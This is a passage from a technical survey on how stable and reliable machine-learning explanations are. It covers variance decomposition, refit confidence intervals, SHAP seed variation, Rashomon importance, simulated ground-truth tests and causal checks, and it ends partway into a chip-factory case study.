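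To estimate the parts, the analyst has to subtract the noise that each level passes to the next. With 20 datasets, five seeds per dataset and four runs per model, the expected variance between runs on the same model is 0.001. The variance between the averages of models trained on the same dataset is 0.003 + 0.001/4 = 0.00325, and the variance between dataset averages is 0.006 + 0.003/5 + 0.001/20 = 0.00665. With only one model per dataset and one run per model, the variance between datasets would be 0.010, and the analyst could not separate it into parts. Even the full design estimates the data part only roughly, because a variance estimated from 20 datasets has a standard error of about a third of its value.

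### Confidence intervals from refits

An explanation can vary little and still be wrong, for example if every model has the same fault. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, include this kind of error in their account. They define the correct answer as the result of applying the explanation method to the true average outcome, $f(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, instead of to a fitted model $\hat f$. For the height of a partial dependence plot at one feature value, the expected squared error is then

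$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\mathrm{PD}_{f}-\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f})^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathrm{PD}_{f}-\mathbb E[\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f})$$

The first term on the right is the learner's squared bias, and the second is the variance between the models it returns. Both terms measure error in the model. The explanation method adds estimation error because it averages predictions over a limited number of cases.

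The variance between models combines two sources, which Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) list in an earlier version of the paper: the random sample of training data, and choices during training, such as the starting weights of a neural network.

Their method trains about 15 models with the same learner on resampled data (the refits). It calculates the explanation for each model on the cases missing from its training sample, then averages the results. The difficulty is that the training samples overlap, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. To correct for this, Molnar and colleagues borrow a formula that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed for estimates of prediction error:

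$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar\phi)=\left(\frac1m+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}(\hat\phi_d-\bar\phi)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of refits, $\hat\phi_d$ is the result for refit $d$, $\bar\phi$ is the average result, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of training and test cases. The ordinary formula has only $1/m$ in the brackets.

Suppose a feature has an average importance of 0.30 over 15 refits, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between refits. The ordinary 95% interval is 0.30 ± 0.06. If each refit uses 63.2% of the cases for training and the rest for testing, $n_2/n_1$ is 0.58 and the corrected interval is 0.30 ± 0.17, about three times as wide. More refits cannot shrink the corrected interval to zero width, because $n_2/n_1$ does not depend on the number of refits.

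Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with linear models, single decision trees and random forests. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and counted how often a 95% interval contained the learner's expected result.

| Data for the 15 refits | Partial dependence | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data each time | 95% | 94–95% |
| Bootstrap, no correction | 38–59% | 25–68% |
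| Bootstrap, corrected | 86–98% | 67–99% |
| Smaller samples without replacement, no correction | 33–51% | 21–56% |
| Smaller samples without replacement, corrected | 80–95% | 59–96% |

The correction helps a lot but often leaves the intervals too narrow, especially for the permutation importance of linear models. It assumes that the similarity between two refits depends only on how many cases they share, which is usually false. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits. The intervals were wide with fewer than ten, and beyond 20 they hardly narrowed further and contained the expected result less often.

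These percentages do not show how often an interval contains the truth. In one simulation, the relationship between a feature and the outcome is curved, but an interval for the linear model counted as correct if it contained the height of the average straight line. To draw a conclusion about the world, the analyst has to assume that the learner is unbiased, meaning that its models are right on average. Molnar and colleagues prove that the learner's partial dependence plots are then right on average too. The same holds for conditional permutation importance under squared error, but not in general for ordinary permutation importance.

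Nobody can test this assumption directly on real data, because the true function is unknown. Regularization is one reason to doubt it, since it biases many learners by design. Comparing learners with different weaknesses is a partial check. If a linear model and a random forest give curves that differ by more than their intervals allow, at least one of them is probably biased, but agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

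Error from the explanation method can be large even when the model is simple and correct. In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues drew samples of 200 cases, fitted a linear regression of the right form to about 63% of each sample, and used the rest to calculate the partial dependence plots. Intervals based only on uncertainty in the coefficients contained the plot's true height 34% of the time, because they left out the variation due to which cases the method averaged over. Intervals from refits contained it 95% of the time.

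Allowing for differences between models can also change a ranking of features. On data from 918 patients, a single random forest ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram (ECG) among the most important features for predicting heart disease. After averaging over 15 refits, sex and a change in the ECG during exercise replaced them. Only the slope of one segment of the ECG and the type of chest pain had intervals that excluded zero in both analyses. Averaging also smoothed a small bump in the curve for age, so part of the bump probably came from fitting one particular model.

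### Missing values

Many datasets have gaps, which analysts often fill with estimated values before training. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, show that this adds another source of variation. If an analyst fills each gap once, all the refits treat the estimates as real measurements, and the intervals come out too narrow. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with different plausible values. The analyst repeats the analysis on each completed dataset and combines the results with a variance of

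$$W+\left(1+\frac1K\right)B$$

where $K$ is the number of completed datasets, $W$ is the average variance within them and $B$ is the variance between them.

In simulations with 1,000 cases and up to 40% of values missing, only multiple imputation gave intervals with coverage close to the intended 95% in most settings. Replacing each missing value with the feature's average performed especially badly for importance measures. For the permutation importance of an XGBoost model, the intervals even became narrower as more values went missing.

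This problem may have little effect on prediction error. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values from a dataset of 1,599 red wines and trained models to predict each wine's quality. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 when multiple imputation filled in the missing values and 0.48 when averages did. But using averages made the estimated importance of alcohol, the most important feature, far too low. The averages were the same for good and bad wines, so they contained no information about quality.

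### Training seeds and explanation seeds

Intervals from refits do not show how much of the variation comes from the explanation method. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a "dual-seed protocol" to compare variation from this source with variation from training. They first trained models with five different seeds and kept the SHAP settings fixed. They then kept one model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different background, which is a random sample of 100 training cases used to fill in absent features. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person in the test data.

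One of their measures is the straight-line distance between two lists of SHAP values. Another is the Jaccard distance between two sets of top three features. If two runs share two of their top three features, the sets contain four different features and the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A third measure compares whole rankings and gives more weight to the features at the top.

The table shows which source generally caused more disagreement in each dataset. The last column gives the share of pairs whose top three features differed when only the SHAP run changed, for an FT-Transformer (a neural network for tabular data).

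| Dataset | Cases | Features | Larger source of disagreement | Different top three, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Training seed | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Training seed | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explanation method | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Explanation method | 24% |

A likely reason for this pattern is that models trained on more data resemble each other more, while the background had 100 cases regardless of dataset size. If so, the explanation method dominates on large datasets partly because of the settings. For Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background to 1,600 cases lowered the share of different top threes from 49% to 19%. For Diabetes, using all 313 training cases lowered it to about zero. Some disagreement remained for German Credit even with the full background, because 16 features have 65,536 possible subsets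 and the software evaluated only 1,024 of them.

Hwang and colleagues also compared each distance with a reference value from randomly disturbed lists. The straight-line distances almost never exceeded their reference value, so an analyst using only this measure would have judged the explanations stable. The rankings still changed because many SHAP values were close together. Any change in the top three features exceeded the very low reference value for that measure, so the percentages in the table count every swap, even those between features with nearly equal SHAP values. A swap in third place may not matter much, but in Give Me Some Credit even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs, compared with 4% in German Credit.

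An average can also hide a very unstable case. For one German Credit applicant, the model predicted a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94, but two of the five SHAP runs on that model gave top-three lists with no feature in common. The median applicant had three features that appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs, while this applicant had none. A lender that gives reasons to individual applicants would need to check each case, or use enough background cases to make such disagreements rare. This can be slow, as a single run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

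Another way to stabilise SHAP, which takes less computation, is to summarise the training data with K-Means, an algorithm that groups similar cases, and use the centres of 100 groups as the background. The centres are nearly the same in every run, so the SHAP values are too. But Hwang and colleagues found that these stable values could differ substantially from reference values calculated with the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-Means and 6% when it was chosen at random.

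Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 to people with debts above 10 and a risk of 0 to everyone else. Three people with debts of 0, 4 and 17 have an average risk of one third, but the risk at their average debt of 7 is 0. Replacing people with an average person changes the average prediction and therefore the SHAP values. Agreement between runs shows only that the variation is small, so an analyst who uses K-Means should also compare the results with those from a larger random background.

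Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is a comparison, not a formal split of the variance. They used the same training data throughout, so the results don't estimate how much of the instability comes from the data. The explanation seed also did not control all the sampling inside SHAP.

### All good models on many datasets

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* combines resampling with the Rashomon set of nearly optimal models. Its algorithm draws many bootstrap datasets, finds the Rashomon set for each one, and calculates the feature's importance in every model in the set. For each dataset, it records the share of good models in which the importance is at most $k$, then averages these shares over the $B$ datasets:

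$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\bigl|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\phi_j(f,D_b)\le k\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal R_b|}$$

Here $\mathcal R_b$ is the Rashomon set for dataset $D_b$, and $\phi_j$ is the importance of feature $j$. Every dataset counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose one dataset has 10 good models, 9 of which rely on the feature, and another has 10,000, 1,000 of which rely on it. The algorithm averages 90% and 10% to get 50%. Pooling all the models would give only about 10%, because nearly all of them come from the second dataset.

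An experiment with 500 bootstrap datasets shows why resampling is necessary. The datasets were resampled from 124 cases generated by Monk 3, an artificial process in which the feature $X_2$ helps determine the outcome. The number of good models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand across the bootstrap datasets. In one dataset, the importance of $X_2$ ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it. Two researchers who each had only one of these datasets would have reached opposite conclusions about the same process, even if both had examined every good model in the class.

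The published distribution mixes disagreement between datasets with disagreement between models, but an analyst who keeps the results for each dataset can separate them. Suppose there were only these two datasets and the importance values were spread evenly over each range. The average importance would be 0.115 in the first dataset and 0.345 in the second, so the variance between datasets would be 0.013, and the average variance within them would be 0.008. More data would be the obvious way to reduce the variance between datasets. The variance within datasets is not quite the same as the training part in the three-level design, because this method counts all good models equally, while a learner may return some of them often and others never.

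In simulations, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* used one dataset to build an interval for each feature's importance, then compared it with the importance that the true function gave that feature in 500 fresh datasets. The interval contained this value about 95% of the time. Each alternative method tested almost always missed it for at least one feature.

The theory behind the method assumes that a model with nearly the same error as the true function also gives each feature nearly the same importance as the true function does. That assumption fails for permutation importance if two features are exact copies of each other. The method also works only for the few simple model classes whose Rashomon sets researchers can calculate.

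The researchers also applied the method to cells infected with HIV, to find genes whose activity predicts a high level of the virus's RNA. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, had an importance above zero in 78% of good models, averaged over 738 bootstrap datasets. The range of importance across good models included zero in 96% of those datasets, so using that range alone would rarely have identified the gene. The 78% result makes LINC00486 a reasonable candidate for an experiment, but it is not the probability that the gene matters in people with HIV. The cells came from only two donors, and resampling cells cannot show how much the result would differ in other people. Generalising to patients requires resampling patients, with far more than two in the sample.

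### Testing the order of two features

Someone who only needs to know whether one feature outranks another can use a simpler test. Caraker and colleagues train $M$ models on the same data with different seeds and subtract one feature's importance from the other's in each model. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ is its standard deviation between models, the test statistic is

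$$Z=\frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M}$$

They treat the order as unreliable if $Z$ is below 1.96. In that case, they recommend their averaging method, DASH, with at least 25 models.

Suppose the differences in five models are 0.06, 0.01, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.05. Their average is 0.03, their standard deviation is 0.034, and $Z$ is 1.98. The pair passes, even though one of the five models reverses the order.

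This is not an unlucky example. Caraker and colleagues state that if $Z$ is at least 1.96, no more than about 2.5% of models reverse the order, apart from a correction for small samples. But by their own formula, the share is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{Z}{\sqrt M}\right)$$

For $Z=1.96$, this gives 19% with five models and 35% with 25. The test is for a nonzero *average* difference, and using more models makes a small average difference easier to detect but doesn't make any single model more reliable. To conclude that only 2.5% of models reverse the order, an analyst needs a $Z$ of about 4.4 with five models or 9.8 with 25. Five models are also too few for the usual threshold of 1.96. If two features are equally important on average, $Z$ will exceed that threshold about 12% of the time, and a 5% error rate requires a threshold of 2.78.

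On breast tumour data, $Z$ had a correlation of −0.89 with how often a pair's order flipped. Part of this correlation is automatic because both numbers are calculated from the same importance values. Caraker and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.56 even in random numbers. Among the doubtful pairs, with $Z$ below 2, the correlation in the real data was −0.53, no stronger than in random numbers. The test is therefore better at separating clear cases from doubtful ones than at ranking the doubtful ones.

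Caraker and colleagues also offer a quicker check that needs only one model. It compares how often the trees in a boosted model split on each feature in a pair. On the tumour data it flagged 49 pairs, 46 of which were unstable, but it missed 73% of all unstable pairs. Their workflow is therefore too optimistic in treating a single-model analysis as reliable when the check flags nothing.

### Scores for automated descriptions

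Researchers who study language models face a similar problem with descriptions in words. They use sparse autoencoders to find features inside a model, and a second language model then describes each feature after reading texts that activate it. The researchers then score the description, for example by asking a language model to use it to predict where the feature will be active. Papers often compare types of autoencoder by these scores.

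In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores depend on choices unrelated to the autoencoder. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared three types of autoencoder. The experiments covered two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scoring methods.

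Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did, for both models and all four scores. For the score that compares predicted with actual activity in Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11%, for a score in Apertus-8B where the collection of texts accounted for 50%. The descriptions stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the instability in the scores.

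Average scores were fairly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. Anyone who uses the scores to choose features for further study should therefore average them over several draws.

The consequences for comparing autoencoders are less clear. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that such comparisons may reflect differences in the evaluation, but their percentages concern the scores of single features, while a comparison uses the average of many. If a new draw affects 250 features independently, it adds 250 times less variance to their average than to a single score. The choice of text collection is a more serious concern because it can shift all the scores together. The average score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across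 four collections. Researchers should thus compare autoencoders on the same texts, preferably from several collections.

A feature's score can correctly change between collections, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on an encyclopedia. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where a feature's specialisation is less likely to be the reason. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and van der Ben and colleagues call their variance estimates approximate.

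### Why the split depends on what stays fixed

The size of the training part depends on the data as well as the learner, because weak data leave more room for models to disagree. With 100 cases, the seed can determine which of two nearly identical features a model uses, while with 10,000 every seed may lead to a similar model. A large training part can therefore be a symptom of too little data, and collecting more may reduce both the training part and the data part. The exception is when two features are exact copies, since more data cannot favor one over the other.

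Some learners make no random choices, such as boosted trees that use every case and every feature for each tree, so the training part of their instability is zero. Caraker and colleagues point out that the feature ranking from such trees stays the same every time someone repeats the training, but that any change to the data or the settings can produce a different one. Their $Z$-test is useless here because the standard deviation between seeds is zero. The ambiguity between correlated features remains, and an analyst would find it by resampling the data.

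Using the same seed for every dataset does not remove the variance that comes from training either, because the same seed may lead the model to rely more on complaints in one resampled dataset and more on discounts in the next. In the telephone example, an analyst who always used seed 7 would find a variance of about 0.009 between datasets and attribute all of it to the data, although 0.003 of it comes from training. The design therefore needs several seeds within each dataset.

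How much of the instability is attributed to the data and how much to the explanation method also depends on the design. Variation between SHAP backgrounds counts towards the explanation method if every run draws new background cases, but towards the data if the analyst chooses one background for each dataset and keeps it. Choices that stay the same throughout, such as the kind of learner or the use of marginal rather than conditional fill-in, don't add to any of the three parts, however much they affect the result. An analyst who reports the three parts should therefore state what changed at each level and what did not.

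### Uncertainty in predictions

Researchers often divide the uncertainty of a *prediction* into two kinds, which do not correspond to the parts above. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data-generating process, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*). In the student grades example, the variation that no model could predict from the features is aleatoric.

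Predictions can be very uncertain while explanations are stable. If the outcome is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the features, nobody can predict it better than chance, but with enough data every good model will give every feature an importance near zero. Explanations can also be unstable while predictions are certain. If a dataset contains exact copies of a feature, models can predict every real case perfectly and still rely on different copies.

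The data part and the training part are closer to epistemic uncertainty, since more data usually reduces them. The explanation-method part is calculation error, which more computing can reduce even if the dataset stays the same. Aleatoric uncertainty has no part of its own, but it has an indirect effect, because noisier outcomes make it harder to learn from a given number of cases how much a feature matters.

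Zhu and colleagues propose withholding an explanation when the prediction's epistemic uncertainty is high. This is a sensible precaution for cases unlike the training data, but an explanation can be unreliable even when uncertainty is low. Hwang and colleagues found that the ranking of features could change substantially from one SHAP run to the next, even for predictions above 90% or below 10%.

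## Testing explanations against known truths

With real data, researchers can't compare an explanation with the function that produced the outcomes, because they don't know that function. In a simulation, they write the function themselves, so they can make the comparison. Wang and colleagues, who also reviewed the 181 business papers, used 81 simulated datasets to measure how often SHAP and LIME recover the truth.

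### Eighty-one simulated datasets

Each dataset has 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers varied four properties at three levels each, and the 81 datasets are all the combinations:

- the number of features (10, 20 or 30)
- the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1)
- the number of squared terms in the true function (0, 5 or 10)
- the number of interaction terms, which multiply two features (0, 5 or 10).

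They drew the coefficients at random between −1 and 1 and added a little noise. For each dataset, they tuned several kinds of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and kept the one that performed best in validation.

The direction score measures how often an explanation gets the sign of an effect right. The researchers take a case, raise or lower one feature by up to three standard deviations, and leave the other features alone. The true function gives the real change in the outcome, $\Delta Y$, and SHAP gives the change in the feature's SHAP value, $\Delta\phi$. The score is the share of such shifts for which the two have the same sign:

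$$\text{direction}_j=\frac{1}{|S|\,|\Delta|}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf 1\bigl[\operatorname{sign}\Delta\phi_j^{(i)}(\delta)=\operatorname{sign}\Delta Y_j^{(i)}(\delta)\bigr]$$

$S$ is the set of cases and $\Delta$ is the set of shifts. When the true change is negligible, the explanation counts as correct only if its own change is also small. For LIME, the coefficient times the shift replaces $\Delta\phi$. A score of 0.5 is about as good as chance.

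The strength score compares two rankings of the features. One ranks them by average absolute SHAP value in the fitted model ($R_j$), and the other does the same for the true function ($R_j^*$). With $p$ features, the score is the rank correlation

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{6\sum_j(R_j-R_j^*)^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With five features, the score is 0.5 if the first and third swap places and the fourth and fifth do too.

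The average scores were high. LIME had an average direction score of at least 0.9 except with the largest shifts, and SHAP did better than LIME. But for some datasets SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, and so did LIME's direction score. The low direction score is worse, because it means the signs are no better than guesses, while a ranking with a strength score of 0.5 still resembles the right one. High averages are also little help to an analyst with a single dataset, who can't tell whether it is one of those with low scores.

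The test was easy in most respects, because the models had every relevant feature, at most two features were correlated, and there was little noise. The true ranking in the strength score comes from SHAP itself, so the score can be used to detect a faulty model but not to judge whether SHAP is a suitable measure of importance.

In 27 of the 81 datasets, one feature is an exact copy of another (a correlation of 1), which made part of the test impossible to pass. Suppose the true function gives one copy a coefficient of 0.9 and the other −0.4. A learner can recover only their sum, 0.5, from the data. If it splits the sum equally, each copy gets 0.25, which has the wrong sign for the second copy, and no amount of data would correct it. This may partly explain why correlation lowered the scores more than any other property of the data. Squared terms and interactions lowered them less, and the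 number of features had little effect.

To measure the effect of accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained 12 XGBoost models on each dataset, with three models in each of four test accuracy ranges, from 70–75% to 85–90%. SHAP's direction score rose by an average of 0.104 for every five percentage points of accuracy, or about 0.31 from the lowest range to the highest.

However, high accuracy did not guarantee that models would rank features the same way. The researchers also compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 features, one of these models ranked a feature first and another ranked it 11th. That was an extreme case. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a dataset with 20.

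*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) takes its known truth from physics, testing explanation methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a chaotic flow with the variables *x*, *y* and *z*. SHAP values calculated separately for each output showed that *y* was important largely because of its influence on *z*. Combining the outputs into one score hid this pattern, so an analyst can lose correct information by summarising it.

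### Agreement between accurate models

An analyst with real data can't calculate either of Wang and colleagues' scores, but can train several accurate models and see whether they agree. The researchers tested two kinds of agreement on the ten best models for each dataset. Prediction agreement is the share of cases that two models label the same way. Explanation agreement is the rank correlation between two models' lists of important features. The researchers averaged each measure over all pairs of models, then calculated how closely the averages tracked the true scores across the datasets.

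| Method | Kind of agreement | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

If accurate models rank the features differently, the ranking from any one of them is probably unreliable. Agreement in their predictions is almost no evidence that a ranking is reliable, because models can make the same predictions while using different features.

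Neither kind of agreement predicts the direction score well. For SHAP, explanation agreement accounts for about 63% of the variation in the strength score but only 11% of the variation in the direction score (these are squared correlations). This is probably because the lists use absolute values. Two models that rank complaints first would agree perfectly on that feature even if complaints raised the prediction in one and lowered it in the other. An analyst who cares about direction should also compare the signs, though Wang and colleagues did not test this check.

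Agreement between models is informative because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each model's importance scores are the true scores plus its own independent errors. If two models' scores each correlate at 0.9 with the truth, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other. If each correlates at only 0.7 with the truth, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other. But if the models make the same errors, their scores can match perfectly and still correlate at only 0.7 with the truth.

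Shared errors also explain why averaging SHAP values over the ten models helped so little. Suppose the shared error contributes 0.04 to the mean squared error of an importance score, and each model's own error contributes another 0.04. One model then has an error of 0.08, an average of ten has 0.044, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.04. In the datasets with exact copies, averaging would make the division of credit stable, but it might still not match the true coefficients. The researchers also compared the average with the best single model, and the average included slightly less accurate models.

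It is unclear whether averaging helped SHAP. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction score, but the appendix reports that it significantly lowered that score and that the significant improvement was in LIME's strength score. Both report that some datasets still had poor scores. Using four times as many background cases for SHAP made no significant difference, which suggests that most of the error came from the models rather than the SHAP calculation.

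Agreement between explanation methods is even weaker evidence, because the methods all describe the same model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP with two other methods for scoring features inside a neural network. In one part of the network, the methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the measured effects of intervening on the features.

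### Errors that every model shares

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the models' inputs included every feature that influenced the outcome. In practice, an unmeasured confounder can distort every model's explanation in the same way. In the earlier example where bad service causes both complaints and the wish to leave, every good linear model gives complaints a coefficient of about 0.5, although complaints have no effect.

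Biased measurement has the same result. Suppose the telephone company's customers make two complaints a year on average, whether or not they later leave. Staff record every complaint from customers who are about to leave but only half of those from customers who will stay. The records then show an average of two complaints for customers who leave and one for those who stay. Every good model will treat complaints as a sign of leaving, even though customers who leave complain no more than those who stay. Tests on new customers will confirm the false pattern because staff record their complaints in the same way.

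Raskutti and colleagues point out that a conclusion about a feature's importance can be stable but concern the wrong kind of relevance. For example, an analyst may want to know whether a feature is associated with the outcome, but calculate what it adds to the other features.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* proposes a way to allow for unmeasured variables when estimating importance. Suppose a lender doesn't know applicants' incomes, and that one rule predicts default among people with high incomes and another among people with low incomes. Applied to all applicants, each rule makes some errors. If the analyst is willing to assume that neither rule is wrong for more than 32% of all applicants, both rules must be among the models with an error of at most 32%. The analyst can therefore find the lowest and highest importance of a feature in that larger set $\mathcal R$ and widen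 the range:

$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal R}\phi_j(f)-\tau-\alpha,\ \ \max_{f\in\mathcal R}\phi_j(f)+\tau+\alpha\Bigr]$$

The term $\alpha$ accounts for sampling error, and $\tau$ accounts for differences between the income groups. With high probability, the interval contains the importance the feature would have in the ideal model that includes income.

The researchers tested this on four real datasets after replacing the outcomes with the predictions of two decision trees. The trees used different features, and the analysis did not reveal which tree had labelled which case. The intervals contained the true importance more than the intended 80% of the time. But they set the error limit and $\tau$ to their true values, which an analyst with real outcomes would have to guess.

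The researchers then applied the method to the FICO credit data. The external risk estimate, a score that lenders often buy from outside agencies, was important in every nearly optimal small decision tree. The best tree classified 71% of applicants correctly. When they allowed for an unmeasured variable by including trees with 68% accuracy, at least one tree did not depend on the risk estimate at all. They conclude that other features could easily replace it, but the result shows only that the data can't rule out such a replacement.

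Even without unmeasured variables, the agreement held only within one class of models. When Rudin and colleagues compared models on the same credit data, an additive model with 73.8% accuracy hardly used the risk estimate. The interval also concerns importance for prediction, so a lender could not use it to learn whether changing a feature would prevent defaults.

### Checks from outside the model

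Finding an error that all models share requires new information, whether different data, knowledge about causes or an experiment. Shuffling the outcomes is the easiest check and adds the least new information.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training on shuffled outcomes | That the learner and the explanation method would give such high importance to pure noise | Confounding, biased records |
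| Repeating the analysis in another population | That the pattern is peculiar to one sample or one way of recording data | Confounders and biases that both populations share |
| A causal analysis with stated assumptions | That the measured confounders explain the association | Unmeasured confounders |
| An intervention with random assignment | That confounding explains the effect of the change | Whether other changes, or the same change elsewhere, would have that effect |

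For the first check, an analyst shuffles the outcome column, retrains the model and recalculates every feature's importance. If a feature's real importance is higher than in all of 99 such runs, the probability of this happening by chance is 1%. With many features, the analyst should compare it with the highest importance of *any* feature in each run, because about one in 20 irrelevant features will pass a separate 5% test by luck. This check would have exposed Molnar and colleagues' overfitted model, which used features unrelated to the outcome, but it would not reveal the confounding in the complaints example, because shuffling destroys both confounded and causal associations.

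Shuffling the outcomes can also reveal a faulty explanation method. Raskutti and colleagues mention work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some saliency maps can be insensitive to the labels used in training. Such a map can't show what a model has learned about those labels.

A second population can help reveal confounding only if the confounding differs there. Suppose another telephone company has customers who rarely complain about bad service, so that complaints there are unrelated to service quality. A model trained on its data would give complaints a coefficient of about zero, and the difference would suggest confounding. If its customers complain about bad service as often as the first company's do, the coefficient would again be about 0.5, and the successful replication would be misleading. A difference between populations does not prove confounding, however, because a real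 effect can also vary from place to place.

The analyst can test the old model on the new customers to see whether its predictions still work, or train a new model on their data to see whether the explanation recurs.

### Photos and the survival of restaurants

Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Can Consumer-Posted Photos Serve as a Leading Indicator of Restaurant Survival?*, followed SHAP with a causal analysis. They collected 755,758 photos and more than a million reviews of 17,719 American restaurants from Yelp. About a quarter of the restaurants closed between 2004 and 2015.

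They first trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a restaurant would survive the next year. Given one restaurant that survived and one that closed, a model without photos or reviews gave the survivor the higher score 70% of the time. Adding information about what the photos showed raised this to 75%. Eight of the 35 most important features by SHAP concerned photos, and the most important photo feature was the share of photos that showed food.

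Zhang and Luo noted that models built for prediction can give biased estimates, so they estimated effects with causal forests rather than reading them from the SHAP values. Causal forests estimate the effect of one variable by comparing cases that are similar in other respects. For each variable in turn, Zhang and Luo adjusted for all the others, as in double machine learning. They then used a forest of decision trees to find similar restaurants and compare the variation that remained after this adjustment. The controls included location, year, competition, and the quality of food and service as described in reviews.

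All the photo features in this table were among the 35 most important by SHAP. For the causal analysis, Zhang and Luo combined the numbers of photos and reviews because the two were highly correlated.

| Variable | Estimated effect on survival | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photos with helpful votes | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| Share showing food | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Share showing the outside | 0.033 | 0.010 |
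| Share showing the interior | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Share on the topic "food and drink" | −0.011 | 0.013 |
| Number of photos and reviews | 0.012 | 0.130 |

The estimates are small. If the share of food photos is ten percentage points higher, the estimated chance of surviving the year is about half a percentage point higher.

Two of the features that mattered to the predictive model had no significant effect, but neither result shows that the effect is zero. The estimate for the number of photos and reviews is too imprecise to conclude much from. The estimate for the "food and drink" topic controls for the share of food photos, a very similar variable, so it measures only what the topic adds beyond that share.

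The other four rows can be read causally only if no unmeasured factor influences both the photos and survival. One of the two threats to this assumption that Zhang and Luo discuss is a lasting difference between restaurants, such as the owner's education. They say the forests account for such differences by treating all observations of a restaurant as a cluster. Clustering gives more reliable standard errors when observations are related, but by itself it doesn't remove confounding. If educated owners manage money better and also run restaurants where customers take more food photos, the estimate remains biased.

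The other threat is a change over time, such as a new chef. Controlling for quality removes this bias if the chef affects survival only through the quality that reviewers describe. It works less well for a change in finances, since new funding might help a restaurant both renovate its dining room, which would attract more photos, and survive a bad year.

A sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an estimated effect. Suppose X has a true effect of θ on the outcome, an unmeasured confounder U has an effect of γ, and X is U plus noise of the same variance. A regression on X alone estimates θ + γ/2. An estimate of 0.5 could mean a real effect of 0.5 with no confounding, or no effect and γ = 1. The analyst has to judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved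 Confounders* (2026) distinguishes methods that describe the confounder, as this example does, from methods that don't specify why the assumptions might be false.

Zhang and Luo fairly describe their strategy as "descriptive while attempting to come close to causality". They used largely the same restaurants to choose which variables to study and to estimate their effects. Setting aside half of the restaurants for the second step would have made it a more independent test. Unlike the SHAP ranking, the causal analysis provides an estimate in meaningful units, a standard error and a list of assumptions that others can dispute.

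### An experiment in a chip factory

Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, tested SHAP's explanations by changing production. They worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes transistor chips in Switzerland in 200 steps. Their data had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 batches. The outcome was the yield, the share of chips that pass the final test, rescaled so that the worst batch had 0 and the best 100.

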